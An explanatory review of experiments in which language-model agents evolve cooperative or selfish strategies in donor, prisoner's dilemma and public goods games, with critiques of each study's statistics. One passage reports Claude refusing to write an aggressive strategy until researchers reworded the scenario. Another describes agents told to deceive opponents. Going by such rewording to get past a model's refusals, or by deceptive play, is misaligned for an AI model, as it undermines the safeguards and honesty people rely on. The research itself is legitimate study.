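Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each model. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed them for the podcast episode *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies* on The Cognitive Revolution, put Claude's result at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units and Gemini's at a few hundred. GPT-4o's looked like zero by comparison. In the short conference version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes plot the GPT-4o runs on a scale that ends at 40 units. According to the table above, Claude's scores correspond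 to agents giving about three quarters of their units, Gemini's to about half or a little less, and GPT-4o's to a fifth or less.

Populations of the same model varied a lot, which the averages don't show. Several Gemini populations became more cooperative for a few generations and then crashed. Two of the five Claude populations never developed much cooperation. Only GPT-4o was consistent. Its cooperation declined in all five runs, although the decline was tiny in absolute terms because its agents gave so little to begin with.

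Three successes in five runs are too few to support Vallinder and Hughes's claim that Claude "reliably" generates cooperative communities. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 15% to 95%. The experiment better supports their more modest conclusion that not every language model can evolve cooperation under these conditions.

In each model's best run, the average share that agents donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and by 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. A comparison of the agents that survived each generation with those that didn't showed that selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run.

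Six generations out of ten is weak evidence that selection favored generosity in Claude's population, since ten coin tosses produce at least six heads 38% of the time. Vallinder and Hughes also call the effect quite weak. They noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, which could raise cooperation even without selection.

### A threshold based on five runs

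The two Claude populations that failed started out slightly less generous than the three that succeeded. Their first-generation agents donated 44% and 47% of their units on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold of cooperation will end in mutual defection.

Theory makes this plausible, because cooperators who rely on reputation also have to be common enough at the start to outdo defectors.

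But five runs can't establish a threshold. If initial generosity had no influence on success, the two failed runs would still have the two lowest starting values one time in ten. The researchers formed the hypothesis after seeing the results. The highest starting value among the failed runs is only three percentage points below the lowest among the successful ones. The first strategies may also have differed in other ways, such as how strongly they punished free riders. The starting values also reflect more than the agents' initial disposition, because agents react to each other's donations during the first game.

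More runs could have tested the threshold cheaply, since one Claude run cost $10.21. If five of ten runs failed, they would be the five with the lowest starting values by chance only once in 252 times. The supplement plots ten more Claude runs with the same settings, but Vallinder and Hughes don't use them for this. A better test would set the first generation's generosity in advance and count how many populations succeed at each level.

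### How the strategies changed

Vallinder and Hughes picked a random Claude agent from the first generation and another from the tenth. The early agent's strategy was to start by giving 40%, then give the average of the donations in the recipient's record, but never less than 10% or more than 70%.

The later agent had a longer strategy. Without a few small adjustments, it was:

- Give 62% in the first round.
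- After that, take a weighted average of the donations in the record (76% for A's, 19% for B's and 5% for C's), add 19 percentage points, and give at most 89%.
- If A gave less than 24%, start from 47% and subtract the amount by which A fell short of 24%, but give at least 25%.

The extra 19 points change how a whole group behaves. Twelve agents that all used the early strategy would keep giving 40%, because each would copy the average it saw. If they all used the later strategy, they would raise each other's giving to the 89% cap within four rounds.

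The later strategy also makes free riding unprofitable. But if everyone else follows the early strategy, an agent with 100 units saves 40 by giving nothing. Its next partner, which by then holds about 127 units, sees donations of 0%, 40% and 40%, so it gives 27% instead of 40%. The free rider receives 68 units instead of 102, a loss of 34, and so ends up 6 units ahead.

When everyone else follows the later strategy and gives 89%, the same free rider saves 89 units. Its next partner holds about 184 units and gives 25% instead of 89%. The free rider therefore receives 92 units instead of 328, and ends up with almost 150 units less than if it had given 89% too.

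If every agent used the later strategy, the population could resist occasional free riders, whereas the early strategy encourages free riding. The actual populations contained a mix of strategies, so free riders faced a mix of responses.

Some of the text that accumulated over the generations had no effect. The later agent planned to give more in the final 14% of rounds, although agents never learn when the game will end. Another tenth-generation Claude agent planned to change its strategy after round 15 of a 12-round game. Selection can't remove clauses like these because they never affect an agent's score. Vallinder and Hughes treat the growing complexity of the strategies as a sign of cultural evolution, but complexity alone is a poor measure of how well a strategy works.

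GPT-4o's strategies also became more complex, but stingier. The sampled agent from the first generation gave 20% at first, while the one from the tenth gave 6% at first and never more than 42%. Another tenth-generation agent started by giving 1% to conserve its resources.

Gemini's strategies rarely included numbers. The sampled agents from both generations planned to start with a "moderate" donation, and the later one added a "forgiveness factor" without specifying its size. This may have made generosity harder to inherit, because a new agent can raise a stated donation of 62% to 65% but has to guess how much its predecessor gave if the strategy only says "moderate".

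### Telling free riders from punishers

Neither of the two Claude strategies includes justified punishment, so agents that punish free riders suffer as if they were free riders themselves. Suppose A refused to give to B because B had given nothing to C. Under the early strategy, B's stinginess lowers the average in A's record, so A loses even more than if it had refused a generous agent. Under the later strategy, the penalty for giving less than 24% is the same however B behaved.

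Hughes described a similar result on The Cognitive Revolution. In preliminary experiments, Claude seemed to punish an agent equally whether it had refused to give to a free rider or simply kept its units.

When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record from three donations to one, cooperation increased less in the Claude populations, and the gains they had seen with Gemini disappeared. They suggest that a longer record may allow more complex norms, or may just give agents a better idea of how generous the population is, so that they know what level to match. The sampled Claude strategies fit the second explanation better, because they mostly average the donations in the record.

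*SODE* (2026) isolates the effect of reputation by pairing an agent with a stranger for a single round and varying only the stranger's public score, which is high, medium or low. The agent has no past or future with the stranger, so if it gives more to strangers with high scores, it is responding to their reputation. The experiment doesn't test whether the agent would assign reputations fairly.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tests how models assign reputations by asking them to judge donors. Most model families are moving away from image scoring, which counts every refusal against the donor, towards a norm labelled SS. In this literature, SS usually stands for simple standing, under which a donor can refuse a bad recipient and keep its good reputation. So newer models may be better at recognizing justified punishment. But an agent in the donor game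 would also have to apply the norm when its own units are at stake.

### Paying to punish

An agent can punish a free rider by giving it less. In a second version of the experiment, donors could also spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units, so the two agents together lost 3x units with each punishment. The prompt reminded agents that others might punish them too.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Change in average final resources |
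|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Small increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

Gemini's agents punished so often that they destroyed much of what they might have earned. Experiments with people have found that the option to punish can support cooperation, and Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude could use it this way. Cooperation rose substantially in more of the Claude populations than in the original version, although the runs still varied a lot.

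The small number of punishments makes this interpretation doubtful. With six pairs per round, 12 rounds, two games per generation, ten generations and five runs, each model had 7,200 encounters. Claude's agents punished in 0.06% of them, or about four times in total, which is too few to have deterred many free riders directly.

Agents may have been more generous simply because they knew that others could punish them. The increase could also be due to chance, because five runs of the same version differed greatly. Vallinder and Hughes had no condition in which the prompt mentioned punishment but agents couldn't carry it out, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the wording.

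### Changing the game, the prompt and the mix of models

The original game doubles every donation. Vallinder and Hughes also tried multipliers of 1.5 and 3. With both, as in the original game, cooperation rose in Claude populations, changed little in Gemini populations and fell in GPT-4o populations. The multiplier greatly affects scores, since the highest possible average rises from about 1,081 units with a multiplier of 1.5 to 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3. The differences between the models are therefore not limited to one ratio of benefit to cost, although all the tests used the same game.

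The prompt is another possible explanation. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that he had tried several variations, though not systematically. Agents cooperated when he instructed them to. A hint that others would return their cooperation had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. Giving all agents the same personality, chosen to favour cooperation as much as possible, made GPT-4o far more cooperative.

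But none of these prompts made GPT-4o's cooperation increase from one generation to the next, as cooperation did in the successful Claude populations. A prompt could raise only the starting level. GPT-4o's low scores therefore depend partly on the prompt, but its failure to improve over generations seems harder to change. These tests are unpublished, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't search extensively for other prompts.

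The published experiments also never mixed agents running on different models. Vallinder described one unpublished run that did, starting with four agents on each model and adding two on each model in every later generation. The mixed population scored only slightly higher than a population of GPT-4o agents alone, and its score declined slightly over time. He thinks the GPT-4o agents first benefited from the other agents' generosity, and that the others then adjusted their strategies and gave less.

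Vallinder expected that one or two GPT-4o agents joining an established, cooperative Claude society would not thrive, because the Claude agents would refuse to reward them. He hadn't run that experiment. The outcome might depend on when the newcomers arrived, since free riding was still slightly advantageous against the early Claude strategy.

### Newer models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all replaced the models in this experiment with newer ones. Vallinder and Hughes published their code and invited listeners on the podcast to test other models with it, but no one appears to have published a rerun of the full experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The ranking of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o therefore covers only three models from 2024 and may not hold for their successors.

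*Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* (Horibe and Toyokawa, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It measured how similar the agents' written strategies were in a donation game. Over the generations, Claude's strategies converged on cooperation, while Gemini's stayed diverse. This fits the results of Vallinder and Hughes but doesn't prove that selection caused the convergence, because newcomers that all read the same advice could become more alike even if the program had chosen their teachers at random.

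Other researchers have borrowed parts of the design. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a donation game in which recipients can gossip about donors. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added a condition without selection to an evolutionary experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their agents solved arithmetic problems and had no opportunity to cooperate.

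Some evidence also suggests that newer models would behave differently. *CoopEval*, which compares ways of sustaining cooperation among language model agents, found that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas they played only once, with or without reasoning enabled. Defection brings no later penalty in a single meeting, but in the donor game it can reduce what an agent receives in the next round. The same models might therefore be more generous in the donor game, but it is still unknown how generous their first generation would be or whether later generations would give more.

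## Do cooperative strategies survive aggressive rivals and mistakes?

In the donor game, free riders appeared only when an agent happened to write a stingy strategy. Other researchers add aggressive rivals on purpose. They have language models write or play strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and let the strategies compete under selection. In long matches, cooperative strategies do well against aggressive ones even when they start as a small minority, but the cooperative strategies lose most of this advantage when errors change some of the moves.

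### Three attitudes, twelve agents

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in plain English rather than choose moves one at a time. Earlier work had found that models choose single moves badly and may fail to detect that an opponent is copying them. A user can also inspect and test a written strategy before relying on it.

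Each request specified an attitude, which could be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The researchers collected 25 strategies per attitude from each model, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python code. They did this with three prompts:

- The default prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy with the given attitude.
- The refine prompt then asks the model to criticize its strategy and rewrite it.
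- The prose prompt describes a situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, without using the language of game theory. The model later adapts its plan to the game.

Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one prose scenario, in which scientists could hide findings from a colleague. It complied once the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

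Twelve agents then enter a Moran process. Each agent has a fixed attitude and, for every match, randomly draws one of the 25 strategies with that attitude. Each pair plays 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After every pair has played, the program replaces one agent with a copy of another, with high scorers more likely to be copied. This repeats until all twelve have the same attitude. Selection therefore acts on attitudes, and a single successful aggressive strategy can't spread because aggressive agents keep drawing from all 25.

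If payoffs had no influence, aggressive agents would win a third of the runs when they made up four of the twelve agents, and two thirds when they made up eight. Selection favours aggression only if aggressive agents win more often than these baselines.

### Results with newer models

In a single-author preprint, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the test with the newer models GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He ran each condition 500 times, compared with 100 in the original study. In the conditions with errors, the program flips each move with a probability of 10%. The last column gives the lowest and highest figures among the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

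| Starting population | Errors | Aggressive share at start | Claude 4.6, default prompt: takeovers by aggressive / cooperative / neutral agents | Aggressive takeovers, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | None | 33% | 2% / 49% / 49% | 2–27% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 33% | 24% / 40% / 36% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | None | 67% | 12% / 47% / 41% | 12–65% |
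| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | 10% | 67% | 60% / 23% / 17% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in every combination. Claude's four cooperative and neutral agents beat the eight aggressive ones in 88% of runs. In the last row, aggression won 60% of runs, which is below its starting share of 67%. Selection barely affected the outcome in that condition, and aggression usually won because most agents were aggressive to begin with.

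Zúñiga Bolívar emphasizes that cooperative takeovers were the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations with an equal start and no errors. This count is less informative than the aggressive share. Claude's neutral strategies cooperated with its cooperative ones in over 99% of rounds, so which of the two attitudes won was largely chance. Neutral agents won 4 more runs than cooperative agents, out of 500 runs.

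### How a minority wins

Defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round, but over 1,000 rounds opponents can retaliate, so a strategy that defects often can end up with less. These are the average payoffs per round for Claude 4.6's strategies with the default prompt and no errors.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive strategy earns | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Cooperative strategy earns | 1.89 | 2.98 |

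A cooperative strategy earns more than an aggressive one against either kind of opponent. In the population with eight aggressive agents, a cooperative agent averages 2.19 per round and an aggressive agent averages 1.32, so the program is 66% more likely to copy the cooperative agent.

The published cooperation rates show that exactly one player cooperated in about 59% of rounds in the mixed matches, and both cooperated in almost none. This pattern arises when tit-for-tat plays a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent, because the two take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points. Two copies of that strategy would defect against each other forever, and Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 0% of rounds. So many of them were probably versions of tit-for-tat that defected on the first move.

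Aggressive strategies are harder to displace when they are the best reply to each other. With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against each other, while its cooperative strategies earned only 1.55 against them. When eight of twelve agents are aggressive, every attitude earns an average of 1.94, so selection favors none of them. Willis and colleagues found that aggressive agents took over in 66% of those runs, almost exactly their starting share. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in only 14% of runs, because there were more cooperative agents, which did well with each other.

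### When moves go wrong

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. One accidental defection starts a cycle of alternating retaliation, and a second error can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If errors continue, the four possible outcomes occur equally often in the long run, and the pair's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. Two agents that always cooperate would still earn 2.89 with 10% errors, but aggressive rivals could exploit them freely.

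In the noisy game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.07 against each other, less than tit-for-tat would have, while ChatGPT-4o's earned 2.62. Part of the loss from noise therefore depends on how a strategy responds to an apparent betrayal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned more against each other, 2.51, when the prose prompt had the model consider a realistic scenario first.

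Errors reduce the rewards of cooperation much more than those of aggression. From an equal start, Claude 3.5's cooperative agents initially earn 65% more than its aggressive agents without errors, but only 24% more with them. Aggressive takeovers rise from 4% to 15% when errors are added. Willis and colleagues add that errors can hide aggression. A defection after a long run of cooperation may be an accident rather than deliberate, so a strategy that defects only occasionally can avoid punishment.

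The models wrote separate strategies for the noisy games, so these comparisons also reflect how well each model allowed for errors. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, aggressive takeovers from an equal start became more common in all twelve combinations and exceeded the starting share in three, all involving Google's models.

With both errors and an aggressive majority, the published table again has three combinations above the starting share of 67%, although the accompanying text gives the number as two. All three use Google models. The highest is Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt, at 77%. The third is Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompt, at 70%, which is too close to the starting share to distinguish from chance.

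### Why self-criticism helps aggression

Asking a model to criticize and rewrite its strategy usually made aggressive takeovers more common. The table shows their frequency without errors.

| Model | Equal start: default prompt | Equal start: refine prompt | Aggressive majority: default prompt | Aggressive majority: refine prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 23% | 12% | 59% |
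| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 21% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 27% | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 4% | 22% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 16% | 36% | 50% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 19% | 66% | 49% |

The rewritten aggressive strategies did better because they cooperated more. A strategy that always defects provokes constant retaliation, and a model can find this weakness when asked to look for any. Claude 4.6's rewritten aggressive strategies scored 2.43 per round against each other, up from 1.00. In a population with eight aggressive agents, the cooperative agents' lead shrank from 66% to 11%.

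Willis and colleagues warn that refinement could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. But counting takeovers alone overstates the harm, because an aggressive takeover does less damage after refinement. A population of Claude 4.6's refined aggressive agents would earn 81% of what full cooperation yields, compared with a third for the original ones.

GPT-5.4 Mini's refined aggressive strategies still defected heavily and earned only 1.07 against each other, so they gained little. Cooperative takeovers from an equal start rose from 53% to 70%, replacing neutral takeovers. ChatGPT-4o is an exception when most agents are aggressive. After refinement, its aggressive strategies earned 2.20 against each other, but its cooperative strategies earned 2.53 against them. Aggression was no longer the best response to aggression, so a cooperative minority could spread more easily.

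### Shorter games

Retaliation has plenty of time to work over a thousand rounds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) instead varied the expected length of the game. Its models saw the record of the match, chose every move themselves and gave a reason each time. Seven tournaments produced 31,949 such decisions.

Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of ten classic strategies and two for each of two language models. Everyone played everyone, and then the program updated the population:

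new number of agents = old number × (score per move / average score of the strategies)²

It rounded the results, restored the total to 24 and repeated the tournament, for five phases in all. Squaring makes selection stronger than copying agents in proportion to payoff would.

After each round, a match ended with a fixed probability that the models knew. Against an opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, cooperating earns 3 points per round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in each later round. If the probability of ending is 10%, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and cooperation earns 30 points against 14 for defection. At 25%, cooperation earns 12 against 8. At 75%, the average match has only 1.33 rounds, and defection earns more, 5.3 points against 4.

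| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: moves that were cooperative | Gemini agents in phase 5 | GPT-4o mini: moves that were cooperative | GPT agents in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

Each model started with two agents. In the shortest games, Gemini switched almost entirely to defection, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and died out by the third phase. Besides Gemini, the only survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that defects first and so rarely cooperates in such short matches. Selection left a population whose members earned about 1 point per round when they could have earned 3.

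Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini ruthless, but its prompt told it to maximize its score, and defection did that. Two language models, a version of Gemini and Claude 3 Haiku, each labelled the same random tenth of the written explanations for moves. In the shortest games, only one of Gemini's sampled explanations that mentioned the time horizon led to cooperation, and in that one Gemini had miscalculated the game's expected length as four rounds. This suggests the written reasoning influenced the move, though one case can't prove it.

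The researchers ran each core tournament only once, so the small changes in the longer games could be luck. They call a 25% chance of ending a "sweet spot" for stability because no strategy gained or lost an agent in the tournament with the newer models. Rounding explains much of this, since a strategy with two agents keeps both unless its score is at least about 12% above or 13% below average. The changes at a 75% chance of ending are too large for rounding to explain.

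A known final round also removes the threat of retaliation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models without evolutionary selection. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Under selection, opponents could exploit such an agent by defecting in the final round of each match.

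### Models from Chinese laboratories

In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the twelve-agent test to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. GPT-5.4 Mini translated all their strategies into code. In his previous study, each provider's model had coded its own strategies, so a difference between providers could have come from how the models wrote code. These are the percentages of aggressive takeovers with the default prompt.

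| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

Without errors, aggression again ended below its starting share in all four Chinese models. With equal starting shares and no errors, its final share averaged 5% across these models, the same as across the four American models in the earlier study. Models within each group differed more than the two group averages did, which supports Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusion that it makes little sense to treat Chinese models as a single type.

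He tentatively divides them into two that resist aggression, Kimi and Qwen, and two that give way to it. With errors, Qwen no longer belongs in the first pair. Its cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressive opponents in about one round out of 1,000, so they seem to have cooperated once and then retaliated without relenting. This works well when there are no errors, but an accidental defection triggers the same unrelenting retaliation.

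Errors gave aggressive strategies an advantage more often here than in the American models. Across all three prompts, they exceeded their starting share in seven of twelve combinations when shares were equal at the start, and in six of twelve when aggressive strategies began in the majority.

To check the effect of the translator, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode eight of every 75 strategies. This raised the number of combinations in which cooperative takeovers were the most common outcome from six of twelve to nine. He concludes that this count is fragile but that the aggressive share is robust. His claim about the aggressive share is too strong, since recoding about a tenth of the strategies moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's share from 9% to 13%. Recoding all of them might move it further.

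### Do the differences belong to the providers?

Zúñiga Bolívar sees the same pattern in his results as in those of Payne and Alloui-Cros, with Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative. The two studies overlap on Gemini 2.5 Flash but measure different things. Payne and Alloui-Cros count how often a model defects when trying to maximize its score, while Zúñiga Bolívar's twelve-agent test measures how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its own cooperative and neutral ones.

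A model can therefore look cooperative in the second test because its aggressive strategies perform poorly. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, which was the most extreme behaviour of any model tested. In runs with an equal start and no errors, they provoked so much retaliation that they took over only 1% of the time.

The prompt can also affect the outcome more than the provider does. With the default prompt, an equal starting mix and no errors, aggressive strategies took over 2% of the time for each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. With an aggressive majority at the start, the takeover rate ranged from 12% to 36% across the four models on the default prompt, but Claude's rate rose from 12% to 59% when the prompt asked it to refine its strategies.

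The 500 runs per condition make the results look more precise than they are. They reduce the error from randomness in the Moran process, but every run for a given model and prompt uses the same set of strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar didn't ask the models for a second set, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a new one.

Payne and Alloui-Cros put models from three providers into one population, along with a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. Each type started with four agents. Claude 3 Haiku finished with five, Gemini 2.5 Flash with six and GPT-4o mini with three. In the round after an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude, the most forgiving of the three, therefore did better than GPT, the second most forgiving, though this was a single tournament.

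Which provider's models cooperate more can change with newer versions. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28%, the same order that Payne and Alloui-Cros found. But GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. OpenAI's models also differ across other experiments. GPT-4o ranked low in the donor game, while GPT-5.4 Mini strongly resisted aggression here. Labels such as "ruthless" or "cooperative" therefore fit a particular model in a particular game better than they fit a company.

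### Beyond two players

The twelve-agent test stops when one attitude has taken over, and no new strategies enter after the start. It therefore shows whether cooperation can defeat the aggressive strategies already present, but not whether a cooperative population could resist later invaders. All agents in a run also use strategies from the same model, while deployed agents would meet rivals that use strategies from several models.

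The agents also can't see each other's strategies before they play. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read the opponent's code. They told some agents to maximize their payoff honestly and others to deceive the opponent when this helped. The deceptive agents used feints but didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. Visible code may therefore make deception less profitable, at least in ten-round matches between programs written by the same model.

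Retaliation is unusually easy in two-player matches because an agent knows who defected and can punish that opponent without affecting anyone else. In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts the cooperators. Willis and colleagues later simulated hundreds of agents in larger groups and found that newer models led to worse outcomes.

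## Does cooperation survive in larger groups?

Cooperation among strategies written by language models partly survives selection in groups of four but nearly disappears in groups of 64. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in three games. An early version of the paper compared older and newer models, and the current version tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

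### Three games for anonymous players

As in the two-player experiment, each model described a strategy in English and then turned it into code. The researchers prompted for either a collective or a selfish attitude, using four synonyms for each (such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or "opportunistic" and "self-interested"). They collected 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game.

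Each game lasts 20 rounds. After each round, players learn how many of the others cooperated but not which ones, so nobody can punish a particular free rider.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the multiplier is 2.
- In the collective risk game, contributing costs 1 unit, and every player receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Further contributions are wasted.
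- In the common resource game, a group of n players harvests a stock. A restrained player takes 1/(2n) of it and an intensive one takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, the stock grows back completely. One round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys it for good.

Willis and colleagues report welfare efficiency, which is the group's total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 is the best. In the public goods game, it equals the share of moves that are contributions.

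### Five hundred users who copy each other

The evolutionary simulation has 512 users, each with an assistant that runs on one of the three models and has one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the program forms random groups until each assistant has played four games. Each user then looks at one other user and copies that user's model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Users can't copy the strategy itself, because people seldom know exactly what their assistant does. A user who switches gets a random strategy from the set for that model and attitude. Mutation also changes each user's model and attitude with a probability of 0.25% per generation.

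Payoffs run from 0 to 1 and β is 1, so even the largest possible payoff gap leads to copying only 73% of the time, but the process repeats for 2,000 generations. The results are averages over the last 100 generations of each of 100 runs.

| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
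| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

If payoffs had no influence, mutation would keep the two attitudes equally common. Selection pushed the collective attitude's share below one half in every case except the common resource game with groups of four.

In the collective risk game, the 23% welfare efficiency in groups of 64 is about the same as the 24% they would have reached if nobody had contributed. Efficiency can fall below that level because a group that falls one contribution short also wastes the contributions it made. In groups of four, universal defection gives 14%, so the 57% reflects real cooperation.

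GPT's selfish strategies made up 65% of the large-group population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common resource game, Claude's selfish strategies made up the largest share, at 38%.

Large groups can preserve a common resource if every member is cooperative. Willis and colleagues also filled groups of up to 256 players with strategies from a single model. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies preserved the resource well at every group size. Gemini's were less reliable, with a welfare efficiency of only 50% in groups of 64. So for Claude and GPT, the resource collapsed under selection because selection replaced the strategies that could preserve it in large groups.

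### How far random groups can help cooperators

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably explains why the small groups did better in two of the games. When groups are small, some will by chance consist entirely of collective agents. If those groups do much better than the rest, the collective attitude can spread even though collective agents do worse than the other agents in mixed groups.

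A single round of the public goods game shows how much this can achieve. Suppose half the population always contributes, half never does, and the program forms random groups of four.

| Cooperators in the group | Share of groups | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 38% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 2 | – |

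Defectors earn 1 unit more than cooperators in every mixed group, but a group of four cooperators earns twice as much per member as a group of four defectors. Averaged over all groups, cooperators still earn less than defectors (1.25 versus 1.75), and this gap of 0.5 stays the same whatever share of the population cooperates.

The Price equation separates the two effects. In random groups of n players, a fraction 1/n of the variation in cooperation lies between groups and the rest lies within them. Variation between groups helps cooperators, because a group of cooperators earns k − 1 more per head than a group of defectors, where k is the multiplier. Variation within groups hurts them, because each cooperator earns 1 less than the defectors beside it. The cooperators' lead is therefore

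(k − 1) × 1/n − 1 × (n − 1)/n

With k = 2 and n = 4, this is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With n = 64, it is 0.016 − 0.984, or about −0.97. Group selection is 16 times as strong in the smaller groups, but even there it offsets only a third of the cooperators' disadvantage within groups. In random groups, it could outweigh that disadvantage only if k were larger than n, but then agents would gain from their own contributions and there would be no dilemma.

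If collective agents always contributed and selfish agents never did, the same numbers, combined with the published settings for imitation and mutation, would imply about 2% collective users in groups of four. The simulation produced 40%, so something besides the chance composition of groups must have protected cooperation.

### Strategies that respond to the group

The games last 20 rounds, and the strategies can react to earlier rounds. Gemini's collective strategies for the public goods game resemble, on average, a strict cooperator, which contributes in the first round and then continues only if every other member contributed in the previous round.

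Let a share x of the population be strict cooperators and let the rest never contribute. In a group of four, a strict cooperator meets three others of its kind with probability x³. All four then earn 2 units per round instead of 1 for the remaining 19 rounds. In any other group, cooperation stops after the first round, in which contributing cost the strict cooperator 0.5. Its average lead over a defector is

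19x³ − 0.5

which is positive once strict cooperators exceed 30% of the population. The same calculation for other group sizes gives these thresholds.

| Group size | Strict cooperators needed to out-earn defectors |
|---|---|
| 4 | 30% |
| 8 | 63% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 64 | 95% |

In a group of 64, a single defector is enough to end cooperation, and nearly every random group contains one unless defectors are very rare. A more lenient rule avoids this collapse but lets free riders exploit contributors. GPT's most typical collective strategy keeps contributing as long as at least half the group contributed in the last round. Three agents using it will support a free rider for the whole game, leaving the free rider with 50 units and each contributor with 30. Against three strict cooperators, the same free rider gets 21.5 units, less than the 40 it would have earned as a fourth strict cooperator.

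Small groups can therefore sustain a strict rule. Willis and colleagues' explanation is incomplete because grouping by chance protects cooperators only if they also retaliate by not contributing when free riders are present. Assortment and reputation similarly have to work together in the two-player games.

The thresholds also suggest that cooperation becomes fragile well before groups reach 64, but Willis and colleagues ran the evolutionary simulation only with groups of 4 and 64. Interpolating linearly between those sizes would be unsafe, because Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the behaviour of interacting language models changes nonlinearly with their number. They also found that interaction can reverse the preferences of individual models.

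### Selfish agents that cooperate

Some of the cooperation came from selfish agents. In the public goods game with groups of four, 65% of moves were contributions, but only 40% of users had chosen the collective attitude. Even if the collective agents contributed every time, the selfish agents must have contributed in at least two fifths of their moves.

Gemini's selfish strategies explain much of this. They often contribute in the first round, unlike those of Claude and GPT, and groups made up only of them still reach good welfare efficiency in the public goods game. Like nearly all the selfish strategies, they defect in the last round. In a group of strict cooperators, an agent that contributes for 19 rounds and then defects earns 40.5 units, half a unit more than if it had contributed throughout. Selection can therefore favour a selfish attitude without destroying much cooperation.

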